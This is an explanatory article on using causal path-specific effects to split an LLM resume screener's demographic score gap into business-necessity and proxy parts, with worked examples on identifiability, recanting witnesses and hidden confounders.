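# Separating business-necessity and proxy paths in an LLM resume screener that can only be queried

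## What is to be separated in a resume screener's scores?

An LLM resume screener is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that an employer uses to judge job applications. The employer gives the model a prompt, a job description and a resume, and the model returns a score, a shortlist decision or a ranking. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, instructed models to rate an applicant's suitability for a job from 0 to 100. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told theirs to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. AI resume screening is common. It was the most common use of AI, at 58%, in a survey of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members by Resume Genius, a vendor of resume software.

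People outside the company that built a model usually cannot see its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or its internal workings. They may have query access, which lets them submit resumes and read the outputs. Gao and colleagues audited fourteen models with 24,024 paired postings each, using a design that needed only the input text and the one-word output.

Query results can be interpreted only for a fixed setup. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of LLM-assisted hiring, collects evidence that outputs shift with the format and wording of the prompt, and that a model comparing several candidates can favor one because of its position. It also cites an audit in which ties and order preferences rivaled the demographic effects under study. "Screener" here therefore means the model together with its prompt and job description, so a model with a rewritten prompt counts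 as a different screener.

Suppose an auditor finds that a screener gives men higher scores than women. Under US employment law, the reason for the gap matters. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination on protected attributes such as sex and race. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, which goes back to Chief Justice Burger's 1971 opinion in Griggs v. Duke Power, a practice that falls more heavily on one group can be unlawful even if the employer meant no discrimination. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quotes this statutory language in a sex-discrimination case against a Pennsylvania transit authority. An employer might be able to defend a gap that comes from years of experience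 this way, but is unlikely to succeed with one that comes from first names. The government's reading of the doctrine is in flux, although neither of two recent steps changes the statute. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), in Courthouse News, reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the employment commission's proposal to rescind them.

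### A gap of 8.88 points

In a small invented example, a pool of people applies for one job, and roughly half of the resumes come from men. Three things about each applicant matter.

- X is the applicant's sex, the protected attribute.
- B is a qualification, meaning a resume attribute that counts as job-related. Here B = 1 if the applicant has long experience and 0 otherwise. Of the men, 70% have long experience; of the women, 50%.
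- R is a proxy, meaning a resume attribute that is irrelevant to the job but informative about X. Here R = 1 if the applicant has a male-typical first name and 0 otherwise. Of the men, 95% have such a name; of the women, 5%.

Within each sex, B and R are independent: men with male-typical names are no more likely than other men to have long experience, and the same goes for women. The screener's score Y follows the formula

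Y = 50 + 20B + 4R + 2BR.

Long experience is worth 20 points and a male-typical name 4, and a resume with both gets 2 more. That last term is an interaction. It makes the name worth 4 points to an applicant with short experience and 6 points to one with long experience. There are only four kinds of resume in this world:

| Resume | Score | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long experience, male-typical name | 76 | 66.5% | 2.5% |
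| Long experience, other name | 70 | 3.5% | 47.5% |
| Short experience, male-typical name | 54 | 28.5% | 2.5% |
| Short experience, other name | 50 | 1.5% | 47.5% |

Weighting the scores by the shares gives the group averages. For men:

50 + 20(0.70) + 4(0.95) + 2(0.70 × 0.95) = 69.13

For women:

50 + 20(0.50) + 4(0.05) + 2(0.50 × 0.05) = 60.25

The gap is 8.88 points in men's favor.

The screener's average scores are 69.13 for men and 60.25 for women, but these averages don't show how much of the gap comes through experience and how much through names. Two other screeners would produce the same averages on the same applicants. One uses only experience, giving 82.45 to every resume with long experience and 38.05 to every other. The other uses only names, giving about 69.62 to a resume with a male-typical name and about 59.76 to one without. An auditor who knows only the two averages cannot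 distinguish these screeners from each other or from the original.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, make the general point that purely statistical measures of disparity cannot distinguish the mechanisms that produce it, even with unlimited data. Their opening example is the University of California, Berkeley, where an analysis published in 1975 found a 14% difference in admission rates in favor of men. Applicants chose which department to apply to, and men and women may have chosen differently. The 14% difference could therefore come from admitting people by sex, which would plainly be unacceptable, or from admitting them at different rates by department, which might be fine.

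There is an obvious reply, which is to look at more than the averages. An auditor with query access can submit one resume of each kind, read off 76, 70, 54 and 50, and rule out both rivals in a few minutes. This is real progress, but it covers only half of the problem. It establishes the resume-to-score link, meaning how the output responds to what is on the page. The other half is the applicant-to-resume link: how an applicant's sex shapes the experience and the name that appear there. No query to the screener carries information about that, because the screener plays no part in it. (The 2 points for having both attributes are a further nuisance, since they belong to neither one alone and any split has to put them somewhere.)

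### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Talk of a gap "running through" something is talk about causes, and the standard tool for keeping such talk precise is the causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may directly influence the second. In the example the graph has two routes from sex to score:

X → B → Y

X → R → Y

B and R are mediators, which are variables that lie between a cause and its outcome. The first route is the business-necessity path and the second is the proxy path.

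Pearl (2009) stresses in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions in such a graph are in its missing arrows. An arrow allows for an influence that may turn out to be zero, while a missing arrow is a claim that there is no influence. The example's graph has no arrow between B and R. It also has no arrow straight from X to Y, on the ground that the screener receives a resume and has no direct contact with the applicant. Finally, it has no hidden common cause, which is an unmeasured factor that influences two of the variables at once. Anyone who uses the graph has to defend these claims about the world. Pearl's "golden rule" is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

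Each variable in the graph has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it plus background factors. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. An auditor can intervene on the name by typing a different one at the top of the resume, but intervening on sex is a thought experiment about what the applicant's career and name would have been.

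Pearl warns against comparing men and women with equal experience and attributing the remaining difference in their scores to everything other than experience. Suppose that both sex and drive affect who accumulates long experience, and that the screener also rewards signs of drive elsewhere in the resume. If women need more drive than men to reach long experience, the women who have it will be more driven on average than the men who have it. The comparison then mixes in the effect of drive, and could make the screener look more favorable to women than it is. Setting everyone's experience by intervention, rather than observing it, would avoid this problem because drive would no longer affect who has long experience.

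A counterfactual goes beyond an intervention by asking what would have happened to a particular individual given what did happen, as in "What would this woman have scored had she been a man?" Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) relay an example in *Causal Inference*. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Counterfactual questions usually need stronger assumptions, often untestable ones, because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same individual.

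### Total, direct and indirect effects

With these pieces the usual division of an effect is short to write down. Let x₁ stand for male and x₀ for female, and let W stand for all the mediators together, here B and R. Y(x₁) is the score an applicant would get if male. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the score if male but with the mediators at the values they would have had if the applicant were female. Writing E for the average over applicants, Yu and colleagues use these definitions:

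Total effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))]

The last two add up to the first. They are called "natural" to distinguish them from a controlled effect, which holds the mediators at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl shows why the choice matters with an employer who prefers men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones, so the controlled effect of sex changes sign depending on the job level chosen. The natural version lets each person keep the mediator values they would have had anyway. Pearl finds the same idea in a 1996 federal appeals court ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else the same. In hiring, the indirect effect predicts how the mix of men and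 women would look if employers treated every applicant as they now treat men, leaving only differences in things like education.

In the example, nothing besides X differs between the sexes at the start of the graph, so the total effect equals the observed gap, 8.88. The screener has access to sex only through B and R, so a man with the resume he would have had as a woman gets exactly the score he would have gotten as a woman. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the textbook division assigns both the permissible and impermissible parts of the gap to the indirect effect, which is 8.88.

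An auditor wants to divide the indirect effect into a business-necessity part and a proxy part. Each part can be defined as a path-specific effect, which is the change in the score when X changes along chosen paths and keeps its old value along the others. For the business-necessity path, the key quantity is the score of a resume with the experience that the applicant would have had as a man and the name that she would have had as a woman. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) calls expressions of this type nested counterfactuals and acknowledges that no data, even experimental data, contain a direct observation of one, because each combines two incompatible states of the same person.

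Their running example is a trial that randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and 552 to a booklet of tips, then measured depressive symptoms. Randomization makes it possible to estimate the total effect of the workshops. It does not show how someone would have felt if they had attended the workshops but had the employment status that the booklet would have led to. The auditor of a screener is better off in one respect, because she can write a resume that pairs a man's typical experience with a woman's typical name and read the score. But she cannot observe what experience the same applicant would have had with the other name.

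### Identifying a quantity and estimating it

Whether assumptions can supply what is missing is a question of identification. Pearl defines a quantity Q as identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data also have the same value of Q. The rival screeners above show how identification can fail. If the data consist of two group averages, the name-blind and experience-blind screeners produce the same data but differ completely in the share that runs through names, so the averages do not identify that share.

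Estimation comes last, and concerns how close a finite sample comes to the value in the full distribution. With 100 men and 100 women drawn from the example's pool, the measured gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and with 10,000 of each, about 0.14. Enough applicants would let us measure the 8.88-point gap to any desired precision, but they would not help distinguish the rival screeners, because those have exactly the same averages. Pearl therefore sets a fixed order: define the quantity, state the assumptions, check identification, and only then estimate.

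The auditor has to divide a gap like this one between the business-necessity path and the proxy path, and can query the screener but not inspect it. The question is what must be true of the applicants, their resumes and the available data for only one division to be possible.

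## When can the effect along one causal path be identified?

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, formally define path-specific effects for any causal graph by choosing a set of arrows. When X changes, the chosen arrows transmit the change, while every other arrow carries what it would have under the old value of X.

The definition fixes each equation's inputs from unchosen arrows at their old values, then takes the ordinary total effect of X in the altered model. As with the natural effects, each person's inputs are fixed at that person's own old values. Avin and colleagues call the unchosen arrows "blocked", though they still carry the old values.

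### Splitting the 8.88 points

Take female as the old value of X and male as the new one. For the business-necessity path, the quantity to compute is E[Y(B(x₁), R(x₀))], the average score with men's experience and women's names. In this mixture 70% of applicants have long experience and 5% have a male-typical name. If the two are independent (an assumption that causes trouble later), the average score is

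50 + 20(0.70) + 4(0.05) + 2(0.70 × 0.05) = 64.27

This is 4.02 points above the women's average of 60.25. For the proxy path, the mixture has women's experience and men's names:

50 + 20(0.50) + 4(0.95) + 2(0.50 × 0.95) = 64.75

This is 4.50 points above the women's average.

The two effects add up to 8.52, which is 0.36 points less than the gap. The difference comes from the interaction. Each calculation changes one attribute and leaves the other at women's values, so neither includes the extra points that arise when both change, which average 2 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.36.

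Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, makes the changes one after the other, so that the path effects add up exactly to the total effect. Giving women men's experience raises the average from 60.25 to 64.27. Changing the names as well raises it to 69.13, so the proxy effect is now 4.86. Changing the names first gives a different split.

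| Order of the changes | Business-necessity effect | Proxy effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience first, then names | 4.02 | 4.86 | 8.88 |
| Names first, then experience | 4.38 | 4.50 | 8.88 |
| Average of the two orders | 4.20 | 4.68 | 8.88 |

Steen and Vansteelandt call an effect "pure" when it leaves the interaction out and "total" when it includes it. They also mention a three-way division, which here would assign 4.02 to experience, 4.50 to names and 0.36 to their interaction.

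Neither order is more correct. On average, women would gain 4.02 points if they had men's experience and kept their own names, and men would lose 4.38 points if they had women's experience and kept their own names. Averaging the two is a convention that splits the 0.36 difference equally. The choice hardly matters in this example, since the proxy path accounts for 51% of the gap in one order and 55% in the other. It could matter a lot for another screener. If the bonus for having both attributes were 20 points instead of 2, the business-necessity effect would be 4.2 or 7.8 out of a gap of 20.4, depending on the order.

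### Recanting witnesses

All of these figures depend on the average score in a mixture that nobody has ever observed. Whether data can supply that average depends on the graph. Avin and colleagues introduce the problem with a medical example. AZT, a drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may get antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. Everything in the example affects survival directly except the headaches, which matter only through the painkillers:

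AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival

AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival

AZT → survival

pneumonia → survival

Researchers can use experiments to find out how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT, but not to answer the same question about antibiotics.

Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so holding painkillers at their no-AZT level has the same effect on survival as holding headaches at theirs. The researcher needs to know how common headaches are without AZT, and how well patients on AZT survive with and without headaches. The researcher can learn each of these from one experiment.

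Pneumonia also affects survival directly. The researcher needs to know whether a patient would have pneumonia with AZT for the direct arrow, and whether the same patient would have it without AZT for the arrow through antibiotics. No experiment shows both outcomes for one patient, and the effect here depends on their joint distribution.

Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness because it has to take one value on one route and a different value on another. In general, a variable other than X is a recanting witness if the new value of X reaches it along chosen arrows, one route from it to Y uses only chosen arrows, and another route from it to Y includes a blocked arrow. Drawn out, this pattern looks like a kite with X at the end of the tail. If the graph has a recanting witness, the path-specific effect is not identifiable, even from every possible experiment on the variables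 in the graph. If it has none, and there are no hidden common causes, the effect is identifiable.

The running example passes the test because experience and name each have only one outgoing arrow, so neither can carry the effect of sex along both a business-necessity path and a proxy path. The example would fail if sex affected an attribute that in turn shaped both experience and a proxy.

Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, put the test in a form that is easy to apply by hand. An effect fails the test if any variable appears under both values of X when the nested counterfactual is written out in full. Y(B(x₁), R(x₀)) has no such variable, so it passes. In a kite-shaped graph where X affects M, and M affects Y both directly and through V, the effect through V requires Y(V(M(x₁)), M(x₀)), which fails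 because M appears under both x₁ and x₀. Malinsky et al. also show that an effect can be identifiable for a whole population but not for a subgroup, so an auditor who can split the gap for all applicants may not be able to split it for applicants over 40.

### Why the criterion works

The proof uses two rules for moving blocks without changing the effect. The first rule replaces blocks on all the arrows out of a variable with blocks on all the arrows into it. The effect stays the same because the variable then keeps its old value, which its blocked outgoing arrows were already carrying. The step from painkillers to headaches uses this rule. The second rule removes a block if every route from X through it already has another block further upstream. Repeatedly applying the rules moves the blocks toward X until neither rule applies.

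There are two ways this can end. If there is no recanting witness, the only blocked arrows left are ones that leave X. Each child of X then receives a single value of X, old or new, and each variable appears in the counterfactual under only one setting of its inputs. Without hidden common causes, different variables are independent once their inputs are set, so the counterfactual breaks up into factors that experiments can measure one at a time. For the business-necessity path this gives

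E[Y(B(x₁), R(x₀))] = Σ E[Y | b, r] P(b | x₁) P(r | x₀)

where the sum runs over the four kinds of resume. In the example it is 76(0.035) + 70(0.665) + 54(0.015) + 50(0.285) = 64.27, as before. Men supply the distribution of experience, women supply the distribution of names, and the screener supplies the scores.

If there is a recanting witness, the process stops at a variable with some outgoing arrows blocked and others open. Avin and colleagues show that the effect then can't be identified, by constructing two models that no experiment can tell apart. Both contain X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a variable M that depends on X and on a background factor U. U is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and affects only M, so it isn't a hidden common cause. The models differ only in how M depends on X and U.

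| Value of U | Model 1: M if X = 0 | Model 1: M if X = 1 | Model 2: M if X = 0 | Model 2: M if X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two models agree on every observation and every experiment. In both, setting X to 0 gives M = 1 in two thirds of cases, setting X to 1 gives M = 1 in one third, and setting M has no effect on X. The joint distribution of X and M without intervention is also the same.

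The two models differ in how X affects individuals. In model 1, changing X changes M for everyone. M goes from 0 to 1 for a third of people and from 1 to 0 for the other two thirds. In model 2, changing X changes M only for a third of people, who go from 1 to 0. Another third have M = 1 whatever X is, and the last third have M = 0 whatever X is. The share of people with M = 0 under both values of X is zero in model 1 and one third in model 2.

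To make the two models disagree about a path-specific effect, Avin and colleagues complete the kite. They let V be a copy of M, and let Y be 1 if V is 1, M is 1 or a fair coin comes up 1. Suppose the direct arrow from M to Y is blocked and X changes from 0 to 1. V then takes the value M would have under the new X, while the direct arrow still carries the value M would have under the old X. Y is 0 only if both values are 0 and the coin comes up 0. In model 1 this never happens, so Y = 1 with probability 1. In model 2 it happens with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so Y = 1 with probability 5/6.

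When X is 0 throughout, Y = 1 with probability 5/6 in both models. The effect through V is therefore 1/6 in model 1 and zero in model 2, while the total effect is −1/6 in both. Even with unlimited experiments, a researcher could not determine whether X has any effect on Y through V.

Every graph with a recanting witness has the same problem. Avin and colleagues prove that, once the two rules have been applied, unblocking more arrows can't make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. So in any graph with a witness, we can unblock everything except one arrow out of the witness, then merge the intermediate variables until only a kite is left. If the original effect were identifiable, the effect in the kite would be too, but the two models show that it isn't.

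### Hidden common causes

The resume example assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both experience and names. Suppose instead that parents' unrecorded wealth affects both what they name their children and how much experience the children later gain. Neither B nor R is a recanting witness, since each still has only one arrow out. But the formula above no longer works, because it multiplies P(b | x₁) by P(r | x₀) as if experience and names were independent.

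Steen and Vansteelandt show where the algebra gets stuck in a similar case. With wealth written as u, the auditor needs

Σ P(b | x₁, u) P(r | x₀, u) P(u)

where the sum runs over levels of wealth. If both factors had the same value of X, the sum would simply be the joint distribution of experience and names within one sex, and the auditor could read it off the resumes. With x₁ in one factor and x₀ in the other, it matches nothing in the data. Recording wealth would solve the problem, because the auditor could then compute each factor separately. That only works for a variable that X doesn't affect. Parents' wealth probably qualifies, but if X affected the recorded variable, and that variable affected both experience and names, it would itself be a recanting witness.

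Shpitser extends the criterion to cover such cases. He leaves out X and any variable that doesn't lead to Y, then groups the remaining variables into districts. Two variables belong to the same district if a chain of hidden common causes connects them, and a variable with no hidden common causes is a district by itself. A district is recanting if X has an arrow into it that starts a chosen route to Y and an arrow into it that starts an unchosen one. The arrows may enter at different variables or at the same one. A recanting witness is a recanting district with a single member. When wealth is hidden, experience and name form a recanting district.

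Some hidden common causes do not prevent identification. Suppose an unrecorded factor influences both years of experience and level of education, and the auditor counts both as qualifications. X then enters the district containing experience and education only along chosen routes, so the auditor can use their joint distribution among men without knowing why the two are related. Shpitser gives a similar medical example. Patients on HIV drugs often stop taking them because of side effects, and a researcher wants to know how much of the drugs' effect on survival runs through whether patients take them as prescribed. Unmeasured general health influences both side effects and survival, but the effect is still identifiable because side effects and survival both lie on the side that keeps the old value.

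The absence of a recanting district guarantees only that experiments could identify the effect. Shpitser proves that, in that case, observational data can identify it exactly when they can identify the total effect of X. The formula is then the one for the total effect, with the old value of X replacing the new one in each district that X enters along paths other than the chosen ones. For the business-necessity path, P(r | x₁) becomes P(r | x₀).

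An auditor can also get around a recanting district by recording a variable that carries the whole effect of sex on experience and does not affect names. If hours of childcare were such a variable, the graph would have no direct arrow from sex to experience, and childcare would be in a district of its own. Steen and Vansteelandt warn that assumptions of this kind are strong and often unrealistic. Here, sex would have to affect experience only through childcare, and no hidden factor could connect childcare with either experience or names.

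### An assumption that no experiment can test

Even without hidden wealth, the figure of 64.27 relies on the assumption that the experience an applicant would have had as a man is independent of the name the same applicant would have had as a woman. This assumption is called cross-world independence because it concerns two incompatible states of the world. The resumes show only that experience and names are independent among men and among women.

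The assumption is easy to miss because the usual reading of a causal graph includes it. On that reading, each variable has its own equation and its own background factors, and all these factors are independent, so B(x₁) and R(x₀) are independent too. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) compares this with a weaker reading that assumes independence only within a single intervention. On the weaker reading, the effect may not be identified even if the graph has no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, and the data then give only a range for it.

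Testing the assumption directly would require observing the same person under both values of X. This is nearly possible with some drugs, since a patient can take one treatment, wait for it to wear off and then take another, but not when X is sex. *Mediated probabilities of causation* describes the assumption as "unenforceable even in a randomized experiment".

Independence could hold within every possible experiment and fail only between worlds. Robins and colleagues use an invented but realistic case to show how this could matter in practice. In a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, who takes the drug is randomized, and a clinic treats participants for a side effect that can damage their eyes. In a comparison group outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and they have no clinic. People also differ in how willing they are to accept medical treatment,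 and nobody records this.

Willingness affects who takes the drug only outside the trial. Its only other route to vision is through use of the clinic, which is available only inside the trial. Within either group, then, drug-taking and vision have no hidden common cause. Yet a person's choice about the drug outside the trial is related to how that person's vision would turn out inside it, because willingness influences both. The standard formula would therefore give a wrong answer for the part of the trial's effect that doesn't run through the drug. No experiment on group, drug and vision would reveal the error, even one that assigned people to every combination of group and drug.

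The same problem can arise in the resume example. A family trait might make parents more likely to give a daughter a male-typical name without affecting sons' names, and also help sons build long careers without affecting daughters' careers. Experience and names would still be independent within each sex, as in the example, but B(x₁) and R(x₀) would be related.

The uncertainty here is small. The data show that 70% of applicants in the mixture have long experience and 5% have male-typical names. The share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and would be 3.5% if the two attributes were independent. The average score therefore lies between 64.20 and 64.30, and the business-necessity effect between 3.95 and 4.05. These ranges are narrow because a resume with both attributes gets only 2 extra points. With a 20-point bonus, each range would be 1 point wide.

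Experiments can still provide evidence about cross-world independence. Robins and colleagues accept that finding no hidden common cause within any experiment would almost certainly make that independence more probable to a Bayesian. They also describe cases in which the question can be tested. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the cigarette affects blood pressure. Then the effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes, which a trial could measure. The equivalent for sex would be to split it into a component that shapes names and one that shapes careers. Such components are conceivable, since parents choose names long before any employer makes a decision, but no auditor could assign them.

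### Linear models

Avin and colleagues remark that linear models allow path-specific effects to be identified even in a kite. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. Suppose the coefficients are a on the arrow from X to M, b from M to V, c from V to Y, and d from M directly to Y. The effect of a one-unit change in X is then abc along the path through V and ad along the path that goes directly from M to Y.

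This works because the average of Y in the mixture depends only on the average of M under the new value of X and the average of M under the old value, and separate experiments can supply both. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the two values of M are related within one person, which is where the two models above differed.

The auditor can also separate the paths if the score is the sum of one part that depends on qualifications and another that depends on proxies, even if neither part is linear. If the example's screener used Y = 50 + 20B + 4R, with no bonus for having both, the gap would be 7.60 points, with 4.00 from experience and 3.60 from names. This split would be the same whichever change came first and however B(x₁) and R(x₀) were related. There is no particular reason to expect an LLM to score resumes this way, so an auditor would have to check.

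Linearity also doesn't guarantee that a regression will recover the effect along a path. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (Shimokawa, 2025) examines when the coefficient on X equals the effect that bypasses the other variables in the regression. In the kite, if we regress Y on X and V, the coefficient on X is a biased estimate of the effect along the direct arrow from M. Including V closes the other route, but V also carries information about M. If a, b, c and d are all 1 and the random variation in M and V has equal variance, the regression gives 0.5 where the true effect is 1. Estimating the coefficient on each arrow from its own equation and multiplying the coefficients along the path gives the right answer.

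## Which causal graphs of a resume keep the two paths apart?

In the running example, sex affects experience and first name. Experience and first name both affect the score but not each other, so the split between the two paths is identified. A real resume fits this graph only if its attributes are causally related in the same way.

First names come close to keeping the two paths apart. Parents choose a name at birth, so later schooling and work can't influence it. But a name could influence experience if earlier employers preferred male-typical names and so helped people with those names gain more of it. Age also affects both name and experience, because names go in and out of fashion and older people have had more time to work. This isn't a problem if the auditor knows the applicants' ages and computes the split within each age group. Yu and colleagues assume that a first name depends only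 on gender and age.

Addresses are much harder to fit into this graph.

### Address and schooling

An address usually reveals more about race than about sex, so let X now be race, with white as x₁ and Black as x₀. Let R = 1 if the applicant's address is in a well-funded school district, and B = 1 if the applicant has a college degree. The screener's formula is still Y = 50 + 20B + 4R + 2BR. Suppose the pool looks like this:

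| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in a well-funded district | 80% | 30% |
| Have a degree, among those who do | 70% | 60% |
| Have a degree, among those who don't | 50% | 40% |

White applicants average 67.52 points and Black applicants 60.76, a gap of 6.76.

Suppose first that the applicants are in their early twenties and still live where they grew up. Their address came before their degree, and the local schools influenced who got one. Race now has three routes to the score:

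race → schooling → score

race → address → score

race → address → schooling → score

The last route is mixed because it passes through both a qualification and a proxy. The auditor has to decide which of the two effects to count it in.

If it counts as proxy, the business-necessity effect depends on E[Y(B(x₁, R(x₀)), R(x₀))]. Address appears only under x₀, so the effect is identified (assuming no hidden common causes). The auditor keeps the addresses of Black applicants and gives them, at each kind of address, the degree rate of white applicants:

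Σ E[Y | b, r] P(b | x₁, r) P(r | x₀) = 62.82

The business-necessity effect is therefore 2.06 points and the proxy effect 4.70. (Here and below, the qualification changes first and the proxy second.)

If the mixed route counts as business necessity, the auditor needs E[Y(B(x₁, R(x₁)), R(x₀))] instead. Address now appears under both values of race, which makes it a recanting witness. To compute the average, the auditor would need to know what share of applicants would live in a well-funded district whether they were white or Black. The data are consistent with any share from 10% to 30%, so the business-necessity effect could be anywhere from 3.98 to 4.06. This range is again narrow because the interaction is small.

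Now suppose that the applicants are in their thirties and have moved. A degree raises their pay, and their pay determines which districts they can afford. The mixed route becomes

race → schooling → address → score

and the verdicts swap. If this route counts as business necessity, the effect is identified. The auditor gives Black applicants the degree rate of white applicants and lets their addresses follow, as they do for Black applicants with and without degrees. The average is 65.05, so the business-necessity effect is 4.29. If the route counts as proxy, schooling has to take both values at once, and the effect is not identified.

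The table of shares, which is the same in both stories, shows that degrees and addresses go together within each race, but not which came first. An auditor who picks the wrong story can be off by a factor of two. Yu and colleagues use formulas based on the distribution of qualifications given the proxies, which fits the younger applicants. They acknowledge that qualifications and proxies may influence each other, and they average over the two orders of change, but both formulas still place the proxies first. In this example, the formulas would give a business-necessity effect of 2.11. For the older applicants, the answer is 4.29 if the mixed route counts as business necessity, and about 4 if it counts as proxy. The address in Yu and colleagues' data is the applicant's state of residence, and people with degrees do move between states for work.

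Where people grow up may affect their schooling, and their schooling may affect where they live later. A causal graph can't contain arrows in both directions between address and schooling, so the auditor has to treat childhood address and current address as two variables. Resumes usually list only the current address. If people also tend to settle near where they grew up, childhood address affects both schooling and current address. Childhood address is then a recanting witness whenever its effect through schooling counts as business necessity and its effect through current address counts as proxy.

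### Deciding where a mixed route belongs

The data can't settle how a mixed route should count, because the question is about responsibility. An employer could reasonably say that the screener rewards a job-relevant degree and that the employer had no part in funding the school districts. An applicant could reasonably reply that the difference in degrees exists because of where Black families were able to live, so a screener that passes it on is still penalizing people for their address.

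Yu and colleagues count every route through a proxy as a proxy path, and say that whether a pathway is fair is ultimately a normative question. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, write business necessity as a list of zeros and ones, one for each pathway, and expect social consensus and the law to set them. For the younger applicants, the route through schooling alone gets a 1 and the route through address alone gets a 0. The business-necessity effect is identified only if the mixed route gets a 0. People deciding whether that route is fair have no reason to consider identifiability, but their decision determines whether the auditor can compute the effect.

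Mixed routes can be assigned by the first attribute that race affects or by the last attribute on the route, which is the one the screener responds to. Without hidden common causes, the first rule always gives an identified effect, because each attribute that race affects directly then receives a single value of race. Under the second rule, any mixed route creates a recanting witness.

In the example, the first rule gives 2.06 if address came first and 4.29 if schooling did, so its result depends heavily on an arrow the auditor may be unable to check. Producing a number is therefore not enough reason to prefer it. The data do not quite determine the second rule's effect, but that effect is close to 4 in both orders. It would be less stable with a larger interaction.

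### Family background

Wealthy parents can buy a house in a good district and also pay for college. If nobody records their wealth, degrees and addresses will be correlated within each race even if the local schools make no difference. The table of shares is as consistent with this explanation as with the other two.

Schooling and address now form a recanting district, as experience and names did when parents' wealth was hidden, so the split between the business-necessity and proxy paths is not identified. This holds even if address has no influence of its own on schooling. If it does, there is also a mixed route, and the split is not identified whether that route counts as business necessity or as proxy.

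A hidden factor can also connect a qualification with the score itself. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) describes a graph of this type, in which the effect along the direct arrow is not identifiable but an effect through another mediator is. In the example with sex and first names, ambition could be such a factor, because it might lead people both to gain more experience and to write better job descriptions, which the screener rewards. If sex also affects the writing, and the auditor's data don't record its quality, the auditor can't separate the effect through experience from the effect through writing. The effect through first names is still identified, because ambition doesn't influence them. Unlike hidden wealth, the writing is on the resume, so the auditor can code its quality and add it to the data.

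### Ancestry

In the graphs so far, nothing influences race. But ancestry determines a person's race and also affects where they grow up, through what earlier generations could earn, inherit and buy. If race also affects address, the auditor can't tell how much of the difference in addresses is due to race and how much comes directly from ancestry.

This is worse than a mixed route because the total effect is no longer identified. The graph has no recanting district, but that helps only if an experiment can assign race or the data identify the total effect, and neither is possible here. The 6.76 points still correctly measure the gap between the two groups, but they aren't the effect of race.

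Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that most graphs in the fairness literature assume the protected attribute shares no cause with any other variable. They are fairly comfortable with this assumption for birth sex in a whole population, which resembles a large randomized trial. They leave race out of their formal analysis because the assumption seems much less reasonable for race.

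An auditor could try to record ancestry and compare applicants who share it. But people with the same ancestry mostly have the same race, so there would be hardly any applicants of different races to compare. This violates overlap, the requirement that each combination of attributes an estimator relies on occurs in the data for each group. Alternatively, X could stand for ancestry itself. Childhood address would then be an effect of X, and the earlier graphs would apply again. But the auditor would be measuring the effect of a family's whole history, rather than the effect of an employer taking the same person to be white.

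A third option is to assume that ancestry affects address but race does not. The auditor can then identify the total effect by comparing white and Black applicants with the same kind of address. But under this assumption race does not affect the score through address, so a screener could mark down every address in a Black neighborhood and still have a proxy effect of zero. Fawkes and colleagues relay a similar worry from earlier work on counterfactual fairness, that if only the applicant's own race were protected, a decision-maker could discriminate by the race of the applicant's mother. This is one reason to require that the protected attributes share no causes with the rest of the graph.

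### Who is in the data

An auditor usually has resumes only from people who applied or who already work in the occupation. This selection can create associations that are not effects of X, even if the graph is right for the whole population.

*W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on correlations in quantum physics, uses an imaginary college to explain the problem. The college admits students who excel at either academics or athletics. The two talents are unrelated in the general population but related among the students, because a student who doesn't excel at athletics must have been admitted for academics.

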